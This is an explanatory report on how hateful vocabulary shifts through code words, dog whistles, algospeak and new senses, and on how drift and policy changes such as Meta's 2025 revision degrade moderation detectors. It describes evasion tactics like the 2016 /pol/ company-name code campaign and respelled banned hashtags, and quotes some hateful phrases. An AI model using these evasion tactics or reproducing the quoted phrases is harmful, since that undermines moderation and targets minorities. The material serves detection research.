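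A word that gains a new sense usually keeps its old one. People still write about paper snowflakes, so banning "snowflake", like banning "MTN", would miss fewer insults but cause more false alarms. In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) make the same point about fixed word lists in general, which produce both missed insults and false alarms as language changes.

A coded substitute is more deliberate, because people agree to swap one word for another. On 22 September 2016, a poster on /pol/, 4chan's politics board, started a thread calling on users to replace ethnic slurs with company names. Google had just announced machine-learning tools against trolling, and the poster presented the swap as a way to poison them. A detector that learned to treat "Google" as a slur would also flag ordinary posts about the search engine.

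*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) found that on the first day of the campaign, "google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its normal rate and "Skype", the code for Jews, at almost twice. The burst was over by 26 September, though both words remained somewhat more common than before. Use of the slurs themselves did not noticeably fall, so the code words did not replace them. On Twitter, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in only 5 of about 3 million sampled tweets on its busiest day. But counting hashtags misses people who used the code in ordinary sentences. Magu and colleagues searched for the code words themselves and found that hateful use on Twitter peaked around 4 October.

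When a code word replaces a slur, the rest of the sentence stays the same. A word-count model treats "skypes" as just a company name, while a transformer can use the surrounding words to detect that "gas the skypes" is an odd thing to write about video calls. Magu and colleagues trained a word-count model on 1,999 labelled tweets, about half of them hateful, after the code had become public. It caught 83% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless ones. In ordinary traffic, where most people who mention Skype are arranging a call, that false positive rate would make the detector useless. One tweet the researchers labelled harmless used the code to warn a racist that everyone now understood it.

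### New targets and old accusations

When familiar abuse moves to a new target, the insults may still reveal it, but the detector has learned to associate them with other groups. The targets of coded language can also change. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) studied a century of US congressional speeches. From their reading, they report that after September 11, 2001, politicians' racial code phrases were no longer aimed only at Black Americans and increasingly concerned Muslims and Latinos.

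An old accusation can return with almost none of its old vocabulary. *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), from the online-extremism research network VOX-Pol, describes a video that a local politician from Germany's far-right AfD shared in February 2026. Text in the video suggested that "an Austrian painter" might have had a point about elites drinking children's blood, with a juice-box emoji beside the word "elite". The painter is Hitler, the emoji is a pun on "Jews", and the accusation is medieval. A detector might react to the mention of blood, but the text doesn't name the group under attack. The ADL, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, gives the 2025 example of "Jew daycare", a phrase for employers of women. It revives the claim that feminism is a Jewish plot. This phrase names the group, but a detector would need information about the claim to recognise "daycare" as an insult.

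Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how a new event, the COVID-19 pandemic, affected classifiers of abusive language. They trained one classifier on Wikipedia comments and another on tweets, all from before the pandemic, and tested both on pandemic tweets about East Asians. On a set in which 85% of the hateful tweets contained open abuse, the classifiers' F1 scores were 0.69 and 0.65. On a set in which only about 8% of the hateful tweets contained open abuse, the scores were 0.27 and 0.29. A classifier trained on tweets from that second set reached 0.74. One tweet that the older classifiers missed read, "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china".

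Part of the gap arises because hateful tweets made up 43% of the first set and 19% of the second, and a high F1 is easier to get when the class is common. AUC does not depend on that share, and it fell by less, from 0.74 to 0.64 for one classifier and from 0.73 to 0.69 for the other. Nejadgholi and colleagues had expected some success, because hateful beliefs often exist before the event that brings them out. The older classifiers did work on the new event, but mainly where people expressed those beliefs with old insults.

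### Dog whistles, euphemisms, slang and algospeak

These four terms overlap in everyday use, and they differ mainly in whom the writer wants to understand the message.

Mendelsohn and colleagues define a dog whistle as an expression that has one meaning for the general public and another, often hateful, for an in-group. For example, "cosmopolitan" means worldly to most people but Jewish to some antisemites. The speaker can always claim to have intended the ordinary meaning. The researchers collected 340 such expressions, mostly American. When they replaced the ordinary names of groups in hateful sentences with dog whistles, Perspective gave the sentences much lower toxicity scores.

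Exposure can make a dog whistle useless. George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on furlough, and critics soon called it racist. In Congress, mentions of Horton's name quickly shifted from very conservative speakers to more liberal ones, who were presumably citing it as an example of racism.

A euphemism softens a message without hiding it. "Ethnic cleansing" sounds milder than expulsion and massacre, but most people know what it means. Slang is the informal vocabulary of a group, and it doesn't have to hide anything either. "Snowflake" and "gammon" are slang insults rather than dog whistles, because an insult works only if its target notices it. Whether they are extreme depends on the definition. "Snowflake" mocks people for being too sensitive, so it is not hate speech under the United Nations'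 definition, but it fits Udupa's category of derogatory speech.

Algospeak is wording that people alter to get past moderation software. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, contrast it with older codes, which were meant to keep other people from understanding. Writers of algospeak want a broad human audience to understand them and are trying to evade only the software.

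The company names of 2016 fit two of these descriptions. Mendelsohn and colleagues count them as dog whistles, and most people would have taken "Skype" to mean the company. But the campaign began as an attack on moderation software, so the names are also algospeak. They gave writers very little deniability when used in a call to gas people. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) found a similar mixture in the comments under a TikTok video about a gesture Elon Musk made at Donald Trump's inauguration. Some commenters openly taught others how to use far-right codes correctly. These lessons enlarge the in-group but also explain the codes to any moderator who reads them.

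### Nineteen words with two senses

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, set out to list English words that have gained a derogatory sense while keeping an ordinary one. They combined nine existing lists of offensive terms and filtered the result in several steps. Their evidence of use came from American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and from posts from 2001 to 2024, most of them on extremist forums.

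| Filter | Entries left |
|---|---|
| None (nine lists combined) | 21,263 |
| Singular words of at least four letters with a structured entry in Wiktionary, an online dictionary | 6,696 |
| At least one derogatory and one neutral sense; present in both old and modern texts; neither extremely common nor given more than 30 definitions | 2,503 |
| A language model, shown only the definitions, finds both an offensive and an inoffensive sense | 522 |
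| Two language models both find that the word's status differs between the early 20th century and today | 23 |
| Manual review | 19 |

In the step that cut the list to 522, Franzese and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, only the definitions, without the word itself or any dates. Language models learn mostly from recent text, and their safety training makes them respond cautiously to anything that is offensive now, so a model given the word "retarded" may treat it as a slur and overlook the older sense of "delayed". Withholding the word removed the model's associations with it, although the model still applied a modern idea of what is offensive.

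The size of that cut is puzzling, because all 2,503 words had already passed a filter for having both kinds of sense. A model that matched Wiktionary's labels would have kept nearly all of them. A version of the prompt with worked examples and quotations kept 2,427, but Franzese and colleagues rejected it as too weak. The version they chose discarded 79%. They checked a sample by hand but give no estimate of how many suitable words they lost.

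Next, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each went through the list twice, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern specialist in online abuse, and picked out the hateful words. A word counted as shifted if a model picked it in only one role. The answers were unstable, with two runs of the same model sharing about 20% of their words and runs of different models about 5%. Franzese and colleagues ran each model ten times, pooled its answers, and kept the 23 words that appeared in both pools. The manual review removed "simp", "yahoo", "troll" and "stan".

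The final list includes "snowflake", "karen", "ratchet" and "curry", each with two definitions. Developers could use it to check whether a detector can tell a word's offensive sense from its inoffensive one, but Franzese and colleagues have not yet tested any detector on it. The list does not show how many English words have changed in this way. It omits "gammon", and because the answers were so unstable, another ten runs might well produce a different selection. The method also cannot find a sense that nobody has recorded, because every candidate came from a list of known offensive terms. Finding such senses is a task for algorithms that search recent posts for changes in usage.

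Five words that the team had chosen in advance as a check, including "snowflake", were all still on the list at the end. This is weak evidence that the method works, because the prompt for the historical role gave "snowflake" as an example of an inoffensive word. All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory, at least in these sources. Franzese and colleagues attribute that partly to the newspapers, which seldom printed slurs, so the method had little chance of finding reclaimed words, which move from derogatory towards neutral. Some of the derogatory senses are not recent, since "swine" and "wench" have been insults for centuries.

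### From fringe forums to mainstream feeds

Benzoni uses the term "lexical laundering" for the process by which fringe vocabulary enters mainstream talk, keeping its extreme meaning for insiders while seeming increasingly harmless to outsiders. In Benzoni's account, users of boards like /pol/ coin many terms, most of which die out. People who are active on both 4chan and X bring the surviving terms to X. Other users then pick them up without knowing where they came from, and the terms become ordinary through repetition.

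ISD collected the underlying data by searching more than 15 platforms for about 1,000 keywords between September 2025 and March 2026. Only 30–50% of the matches were relevant, so ISD sorted them with a language model, which had an F1 of 0.87 against hand-coded samples. That left about 305,000 antisemitic posts. A quarter of these came from 4chan, but ISD had kept only a fifth of the 4chan posts it collected. Benzoni estimates that 4chan's true share is around 60%.

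Benzoni follows four terms that have travelled different distances:

- A homophobic slur, used as a suffix to form antisemitic compounds, has hardly left 4chan, where nearly three-quarters of its uses occurred. It is too openly abusive for anyone to pass off as a joke.
- "Gorillion" mocks the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Its use on forums stayed flat for years, then its use on X rose sharply from October 2023, as the war in Gaza began.
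- "Goyslop" was almost confined to forums through 2023 and spread across X, Reddit, YouTube and Bluesky from late 2025, helped by health and wellness influencers. One of them used it in 37 videos in six months. A candidate for governor of Florida applied it to school meals, and later said it was funny and denied being antisemitic.
- "-maxxing", as in "looksmaxxing", started among incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. It became a general suffix for self-improvement, and extremists now attach it to "Jew".

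The monthly counts show when and where a term became common, but not what each writer meant by it or whether 4chan users carried it over. Benzoni notes that many newer users of "goyslop" mean only junk food or bad television and hardly know of the antisemitic idea, so the word has kept its insider meaning for only some users. "-maxxing" fits the theory least well, since it was never antisemitic and most of its current audience does not recognize its origin. Independent evidence does support the general movement of terms from 4chan to other sites. In *Travelling tokens*, Peeters, Tuters and colleagues found that extreme vocabulary from /pol/ later appeared in readers' comments on the right-wing site Breitbart News.

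A detector trained on forum posts, where "goyslop" appears among open slurs, might flag every complaint about a school canteen that uses the word, while one trained on mainstream posts might treat it as harmless. Benzoni argues that systems which compare the meaning of posts instead of matching words will also fail, because the new uses are so similar to normal talk about food. That is plausible, but ISD did not test it. ISD's own language model separated antisemitic posts from others fairly well, but only on posts already selected by keyword, and its score also covers open slurs.

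### Sorting disguises by how readers decode them

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of coded language that sorts expressions by how a writer hides the meaning and a reader recovers it, regardless of topic or motive. Its 11 classes, with 33 subdivisions, cover altered spellings, similar sounds, abbreviations, formal ciphers, new meanings for existing signs, word-building, nicknames for particular people or organisations, roundabout description, metaphor, pictures, and other languages or scripts. The company names of 2016 would count as existing signs with new meanings. The taxonomy does not cover familiar abuse aimed at a new target, because the writer has not disguised anything.

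To test the taxonomy, Firoozfar and colleagues had two annotators mark the coded expressions in 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Of the 1,737 expressions the annotators found, 14.8% combined more than one mechanism, so some forms that look new are recombinations of old ones. The researchers then asked three language models to find the posts with coded language, with and without the taxonomy in the prompt. The taxonomy raised GPT-5.4's macro F1 from 0.771 to 0.839, DeepSeek V4's from 0.790 to 0.822 and Sonnet 4.6's from 0.816 to 0.830. With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found 77% of the coded posts instead of 60%, and its precision fell only from 88% to 86%. Two older, narrower taxonomies made GPT-5.4 slightly worse than no taxonomy.

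Firoozfar and colleagues also trained a word-count model on the labelled posts and tested it only on posts collected with keywords absent from its training data. This closely resembles using a detector on posts that contain new terms. The model's macro F1 was 0.677.

People also use codes to discuss sex, drugs or suicide on platforms that might otherwise hide their posts, so a coded post is not necessarily extreme. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend the taxonomy for a first screening, not for automatic removal. Writers can disguise a text only so far, because its meaning becomes harder to recover the more they alter it. Fillies and colleagues found this effect with language models standing in for human readers.

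## What drift is and how it lowers a detector's performance

Drift is any change over time in the joint distribution of posts and their correct labels. For example, a new slur can appear, extreme posts can become rarer or more common, or a site can change its rules. Drift can lower a detector's performance even when the detector does not change, because the site's posts and labels come to differ from those the detector learned from.

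### What can change

Let x be a post and y its correct label, 1 if the post is extreme and 0 if it is acceptable. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability that a randomly chosen post has the text x and the label y. According to Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, there is drift between two points in time if, for some x,

p₀(x, y) ≠ p₁(x, y)

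where p₀ is the earlier distribution and p₁ the later one. Two different products give the same joint probability:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

In the first product, p(x) describes what people post, and p(y|x) is the probability that a post with the text x has the label y. Input drift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. People write different things, but the rule for labeling them does not change. Rule drift is a change in which posts count as extreme. It changes p(y|x) because the same text now has a different correct label.

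In the second product, p(y) is the share of posts that are extreme, and p(x|y) describes what extreme and acceptable posts look like. Class-mix drift is a change in p(y). In the simplest case p(x|y) stays fixed, so extreme posts become more or less common on a site but look the same as before.

| | What changes | What stays fixed in the simplest case | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | What people post | The correct label of each text | Virtual drift, data drift, covariate shift |
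| Class-mix drift | The share of extreme posts | What each class of post looks like | Prior probability shift, label shift |
| Rule drift | The correct label of some texts | What people post | Real concept drift, concept shift |

Researchers use the other names inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues found a paper that defined covariate shift in two incompatible ways. "Concept drift" can mean any drift or only rule drift. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some researchers use "drift" only for slow changes and call a sudden change a "shift".

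Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, apply the distinction between real and virtual drift to newspaper comments. Real drift happens when moderators change their minds about what is abusive, for example because a new regulation takes effect. Virtual drift, which Justen and colleagues consider more likely, happens when the language or targets of abuse change. They also count a change in the share of abusive comments as virtual drift.

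### Three changes to the same example

The detector from the earlier example screens 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are extreme. It flags 800 of the extreme posts and 990 of the acceptable ones, so its recall is 80% and its precision about 45%. The three changes below are hypothetical, and each starts from these figures.

Suppose a third of the extreme posts adopt a code word that is new to the detector. It flags only 20% of these posts but still flags 80% of the rest. It therefore catches 67 of the 333 posts with the new word and 533 of the other 667, or 600 of 1,000 in all, and recall falls from 80% to 60%. The detector still raises 990 false alarms, so precision falls to about 38%.

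The number of extreme posts halves to 500, and the detector flags 400 of them. It also wrongly flags 995 of the 99,500 acceptable posts. Recall is still 80%, but precision falls to about 29%.

**A more permissive rule.** The site decides to allow 300 of the 1,000 extreme posts. The text of the posts doesn't change, and the detector flags the same 1,790 posts. It flags the 300 newly allowed posts at the usual rate of 80%, so 240 flags that used to be correct are now false alarms. The detector still catches 80% of the remaining extreme posts (560 of 700), but its precision falls to about 31%.

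| | Extreme posts | Extreme posts missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 200 | 990 | 80% | 45% | 0.57 |
| New term | 1,000 | 400 | 990 | 60% | 38% | 0.46 |
| Fewer extreme posts | 500 | 100 | 995 | 80% | 29% | 0.42 |
| More permissive rule | 700 | 140 | 1,230 | 80% | 31% | 0.45 |

A site that monitored only F1 would worry most about the wrong one of these changes. F1 is lowest when extreme posts become rarer, although users then see half as many missed extreme posts as before and the detector separates extreme from acceptable posts just as well. The new term lowers F1 the least, but it causes the detector to let through twice as many extreme posts.

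Precision depends heavily on the share of posts that are extreme. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets on one day in September 2022 were hateful. At that share, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 19%.

The effect of a rule change on recall depends on which posts the change covers. If all 300 newly permitted posts were ones the detector flags, it would catch 500 of the remaining 700, and recall would fall to 71%. Something like this could happen at a site that starts to allow reclaimed slurs, since some detectors flag nearly all of them.

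Input drift can also affect acceptable posts. Suppose that after a terrorist attack, 2,000 of the 99,000 acceptable posts discuss the news, and the detector flags 10% of them because they mention killing and religion. False alarms rise from 990 to 1,170 and precision falls to 41%, even though what extremists write hasn't changed. Other input drift is harmless. If people start discussing a new phone and the detector correctly scores those posts near zero, its error rates hardly change. Gama and colleagues point out that a model needs adapting only when the change affects its decisions.

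### Where the categories overlap

The more permissive rule also reduced the share of extreme posts from 1% to 0.7%, which counts as class-mix drift under the broad definition. New terms can also cause class-mix drift if people use them to write additional extreme posts rather than to reword posts they would have written anyway.

Class-mix drift can change p(y|x) even when the rule stays the same. Suppose an ambiguous sentence is extreme in half of the posts where it appears and harmless in the other half. If extreme posts become half as common, there is one extreme use for every two harmless ones, and the probability that the sentence is extreme falls from a half to a third. If the text fully determines the label, the probability is always 0 or 1, so a change in the class mix cannot alter it. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that, in that case, a change in the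 class mix also meets the definition of covariate shift. Justen and colleagues call class-mix drift virtual, which is strictly correct only under that condition. The same condition applies to the definition in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021), which describes a type of virtual drift where p(y) changes but p(x|y) and p(y|x) both stay fixed.

The direction of cause and effect can also be ambiguous. Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between the two products according to whether the input determines the label or the label determines the input. Credit card fraud is an example of the first, because what the customer does determines whether it is fraud, and medical diagnosis is an example of the second, because the disease causes the symptoms. Moderation fits both descriptions, because a moderator derives the label from the text and a writer's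 hatred produces the text.

The choice affects how researchers would classify the new code word. If the text determines the label, the code word counts as covariate shift, because p(x) has changed but the correct label of each text has not. If the writer's hatred determines the text, it counts as concept shift under Moreno-Torres and colleagues' definition, because extreme posts look different but their share is the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) adds that such definitions often leave open whether the remaining distributions also change.

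Researchers also disagree about how often several components change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside because they considered them rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) reports that p(x) and p(y|x) change together in many real applications. Extreme speech seems to fit the 2020 paper's description better. For example, the meaning, topic and tone of "gammon" changed together. Di Bonaventura and colleagues measured the combined effect of such changes on models without trying to separate them.

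### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

Each of the three kinds of drift can happen at different speeds. The pandemic caused abrupt drift in newspaper comments, where words such as "quarantine" suddenly became common. Gama and colleagues distinguish two slower patterns. In gradual drift, the old and new forms alternate for a while, as when writers use a slur one day and its code word the next. In incremental drift, the change passes through intermediate stages, as when a spelling changes one letter at a time. The speed affects whether a detector's scores drop suddenly or decline over months.

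Drift can also recur. An old accusation may come back after years of disuse, or abuse of a minority may flare up before every election. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines concept drift as unforeseeable change, so it would not count the election pattern if people could predict it. It treats predictable changes, such as hot summers and cool winters, as part of what a model should learn. A broader definition that includes foreseeable changes is more useful for measuring a detector's decline, because a detector trained only on posts from quiet months will make the same mistakes whether or not anybody expected the election. Whether a change is foreseeable still matters for planning, since a site can prepare for an election but not for a pandemic.

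A brief burst may not be drift. Gama and colleagues classify one-off deviations as outliers, which require no adaptation. The company-name campaign of September 2016 looked like an outlier at first, and a moderator could not have known at the time that the code words would stay in use after the burst.

### Drift caused by enforcement

*Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a lender whose model shows that people who wear Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than people who wear sneakers. Once the lender bases decisions on this pattern, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy, so shoes no longer help predict repayment.

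Moderation may have the same effect. Digital Hate Review, a journal that published its first issue in September 2026, summarises an argument by Patrick Wu and colleagues that people tend to swap a word for a new one once moderation software can recognise it. The detector then has to judge posts that its own earlier decisions helped to shape. The argument needs five premises:

1. The site penalises posts containing the term, or writers expect it to.
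2. Writers work out which words caused the penalty.
3. They reword the message instead of dropping it, leaving the site or accepting the penalty.
4. Readers understand the replacement, and enough writers adopt it.
5. The detector fails to recognise the replacement.

Penalties are rarer than the argument suggests, at least on some platforms. Tonneau and colleagues rechecked the tweets they studied after five months and found 80% of the hateful ones still online. Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the users who posted them. Hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than other tweets, whereas scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets. When enforcement is this loose, writers have little reason to change their vocabulary and little chance to learn which words are risky. Moderation was stricter at the German newspaper that Justen and colleagues studied,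 where moderators checked every comment before publication and rejected about 6.5%.

People can adopt code words just because they expect a penalty. The campaign on /pol/ to use company names as code words began when Google announced new moderation tools, not after a post was deleted. The code words did not replace the slurs.

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found direct evidence that some users of the game platform reword what the filter blocks within a conversation. However, its examples concern private information rather than hate, and a chat filter gives users much faster feedback than a moderation team does.

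The best evidence that rewording can change a whole community's language comes from Instagram, though it also concerns a different kind of content. Around April 2012, Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, analysed 2.4 million posts from 2011 to 2014 that used one of 17 restricted hashtags or 672 respelled variants. The share of posts with a variant was 13.1 percentage points higher after the ban than before it. On Twitter, which had no such ban, the share changed by 3.4 points, which could be chance. Over the whole period, 51.9% of the Instagram posts contained a variant, compared with 15.0% of the tweets. The Instagram variants also moved further from the original spellings over time, which is incremental drift.

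The comparison with Twitter makes it unlikely that a general fashion for odd spellings explains the result. The comparison is imperfect because the two sites had somewhat different users and the Twitter sample contained only 4,043 tweets. Instagram also blocked searches for many of the banned tags, so the researchers had to find posts through other tags, which may have inflated the share of variants. This should have affected posts from before and after the ban alike, because the researchers collected them in 2014. A greater difficulty is that Instagram banned particular hashtags, and changing one letter gets round such a ban. A trained detector also uses the rest of the post, so a respelling may not evade it, and its decisions give writers fewer clues about which word to change.

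Some people respond to moderation by stopping their hateful language instead of rewording it. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) cites a study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues of several hateful communities that Reddit closed in 2015. Members who stayed on Reddit reduced their hate speech by at least 80%. That figure doesn't cover members who left, and a count based on known hateful words would miss any replacements. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024) reviews evidence that people who stayed after a ban used less in-group language, but also that new variants of restricted terms appeared. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) tracked the distinctive vocabulary of 15 banned Reddit communities and found that the response varied between communities and between users of the same community.

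Moderation can also cause drift by deterring people from posting extreme content. If the number of extreme posts in the worked example fell from 1,000 to 200, the detector would catch 160 of them and raise 998 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 45% to 14%.

A group may also keep using a flagged term because members recognise one another by it. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech emergence* (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) describes coded language as a way both to create a sense of belonging and to avoid detection. A term that signals membership loses much of its value if members replace it every time a moderator learns it. Fillies and colleagues argue that readers who have a lot in common with the writer can understand more heavily disguised language.

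Stewart and colleagues' results suggest that Instagram members had both motives. Newcomers who later stayed for a long time were especially likely to use the variants, and posts with more heavily altered spellings got slightly more likes. But individual members gradually went back to the standard spellings, although they had as much reason to avoid the ban as anyone. That fits the idea that newcomers used the variants to prove they belonged. Stewart and colleagues could not rule out a simpler explanation, that some "newcomers" were banned members who had opened new accounts and were being more careful.

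For hate speech, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the journal's summary. Enforcement sometimes leads people to invent new terms. How often this happens depends on how strict and predictable the enforcement is, and on what the old term means to its users. Many new terms have other origins. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* notes that slurs also emerge from new prejudices and hostility towards new targets.

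Enforcement can distort a detector's future training data even if users' language stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the problem in credit scoring, where a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, if a site deletes flagged posts and keeps no copy, the extreme posts that researchers later collect from it will mainly be ones the detector missed. The newspaper in Justen and colleagues' study avoided this by storing rejected comments along with the rest.

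### Is a sense shift a change in the input or the rule?

Suppose that 1,000 posts in South Sudan consist only of the phone company MTN's slogan, "Everywhere you go", and all come from customers. Later, after the company's name has become a slur against Dinka people, another 1,000 posts contain the same text, but 900 come from customers and 100 from people insulting the Dinka. The site's ban on ethnic slurs has not changed.

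If x is only the text, the probability that x is extreme has risen from 0 to 0.1. This change in p(y|x) is real concept drift by Gama and colleagues' definition. A detector that reads only the text must give all 1,000 posts the same score, so it will either miss 100 insults or wrongly flag 900 customers. Franzese and colleagues stress that words that gain a hateful sense usually keep their ordinary one. If the ordinary sense died out, the probability would rise to 1, and the detector could learn the new label.

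Now let c be the context in which a post appears. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|x, c) · p(c|x)

The slogan has a probability of 0 of being extreme in a customer's post and 1 in an insult to the Dinka. These probabilities stay the same, but p(c|x), the mix of contexts in which people use the slogan, has changed from all customers to 90% customers and 10% insults. So if x includes the context, the sense shift is input drift. Gama and colleagues trace the term "virtual drift" to a 1993 paper by Widmer and Kubat, where it meant changes that come from an incomplete representation of the data and not from a change in the concept. A sense shift seen through text alone fits that older meaning well.

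It is harder to decide how much context x must include. In Strippel and colleagues' volume, Anna Litvinenko places contexts on a spectrum from situational to sociocultural. Situational context includes the rest of the thread, which a site could send to the detector with the post. But the thread alone doesn't determine the label, because before the slur existed, quoting the slogan in a hostile thread about the Dinka would have been puzzling rather than insulting. The detector also needs the sociocultural fact that people now use the company's name as a slur, which must come from its training data or its instructions.

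The distinction between input drift and rule drift becomes useless if x includes too much context. If x also included the site's current policy, even a policy change would count as input drift, and nothing could count as rule drift. It is more practical to define x as whatever the detector receives. For a detector that reads only text, a sense shift is then a change in p(y|x), even though nobody has changed the rule.

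Checking whether old labels are still correct can distinguish a sense shift from a rule change. When a site changes its rules, some of the labels in its training data become wrong and must be corrected. After a sense shift, a customer's old post quoting the MTN slogan is still correctly labeled acceptable, but the training data contain no examples of the new insult.

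## When the rule for what counts as extreme changes

On 7 January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it a hateful conduct policy. Some statements that moderators had to remove on 6 January were allowed the next day. Such rule drift is routine on large platforms. The change log of Meta's earlier policy lists 25 dates between May 2018 and February 2024, about one every three months, though many of the edits may have been small.

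### Which of Meta's labels became wrong

The table compares the earlier policy with the current one, Meta's *Hateful Conduct*.

| Statement | Earlier policy | Current policy | An old "extreme" label is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or transgender people are mentally ill | Bans it as an insult | Explicitly allows it | Wrong |
| Women should not serve in the military | Bans it as economic exclusion | Explicitly allows it | Wrong |
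| A transgender person is an "it" | Bans it by name | Does not list it | Probably wrong |
| "I hate" a protected group | Bans it by name | Does not list it, but still bans expressions of contempt | Uncertain |
| Black people are like farm equipment | Bans it as dehumanising | Bans it as a harmful stereotype | Still right |

Deleted lines are harder to interpret than new permissions. As The Independent pointed out, the public policy only summarises the detailed and mostly secret rules that Meta's moderators follow, so a missing example does not prove that Meta now allows the statement. An outsider can correct the labels in the first two rows with confidence, but not those in the next two. Posts from the pandemic also need checking, because the earlier policy banned claims that a protected group had spread the coronavirus and the current one has no such line.

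At the same time, Meta stopped searching automatically for most hateful posts and now relies mainly on users' reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* covers the testimony of Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, to an Australian royal commission in July 2026. Facebook removed 5.8 million hateful items in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79%. When the commissioner asked for a plausible explanation, Good answered, "I truly don't know." Both a more permissive rule and checking fewer posts would reduce removals.

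Developers who use removals as labels, counting every post that stays online as acceptable, will now train their detector to treat many posts as harmless when nobody at Meta has looked at them. This problem predates Meta's revision, since Tonneau and colleagues found most hateful tweets still online under a Twitter policy that banned them.

Meta's published rates do not show how much hate its users see, because Meta counts only violations of its own rule. A post that the new rule allows no longer adds to prevalence, however many people see it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes the prevalence of violating content as steady in most areas and puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook. *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, from Australia's Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI), argues that if Facebook really stopped removing so much hate speech, prevalence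 should have risen, unless hardly anyone would have seen the posts that Facebook used to remove.

Researchers outside a platform can measure abuse by the same standard before and after the platform changes its rules. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used language models to label nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before Meta's rule change to 78,000 in the six months after it, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Meta's new definition cannot explain that rise. But Meta had probably deleted more of the earlier comments before anyone could collect them, so the figures reflect both what people wrote and what Meta left up. The labels were also only about 79% accurate in manual checks, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and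 threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

### A perfect score on an old test

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example of rule drift from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform also known as RedNote. They collected 50,000 posts on hostility between men and women and sorted them into four levels of risk. A policy change then moved 10,000 of the posts to a different level, although their content was the same. A detector that reproduced every old label would score 100% on the old test set and 80% on the new one, so a team that kept only the old set would see no decline. The 20% figure is specific to this collection and policy change, and other revisions may affect far fewer posts.

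More training examples will help a detector that misses a new slur. But after a rule change, adding new examples to the old ones produces a training set with contradictory labels, unless someone first corrects or removes the outdated ones.

Moderators who all follow last year's rule are hard to spot because they still agree with one another. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) measures how often moderators agree with one another and, separately, how often they match labels set by experts. High agreement with low correctness means that moderators are making the same mistake. This would happen if a whole team missed the announcement of a new rule, and measuring agreement alone would not reveal it.

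Labels can also shift when the policy stays the same. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Hate speech is a more subjective category than nudity, so its labels are probably at least as vulnerable to such changes.

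### Dating labels and redoing them

Pinterest ties every label to one fixed version of its policy and publishes each edition of its expert-labelled test set as a dataset that nobody can alter. An engineer can then tell whether a score fell because the detector changed or because the labels did. Outside researchers seldom have access to such records, but they can track when the public rules change. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) documents Meta's January revision for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to platforms' terms.

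Relabelling posts is expensive, and *CoPE* (2025) describes a way to do less of it. The developers wrote two versions of a policy and had an automated tool label the same posts under each. They set aside the posts that got the same label both times, and people reviewed only the rest. This meant the developers didn't have to relabel everything whenever they changed a policy significantly. However, the method doesn't catch mistakes that the tool makes under both versions, because no person sees those posts.

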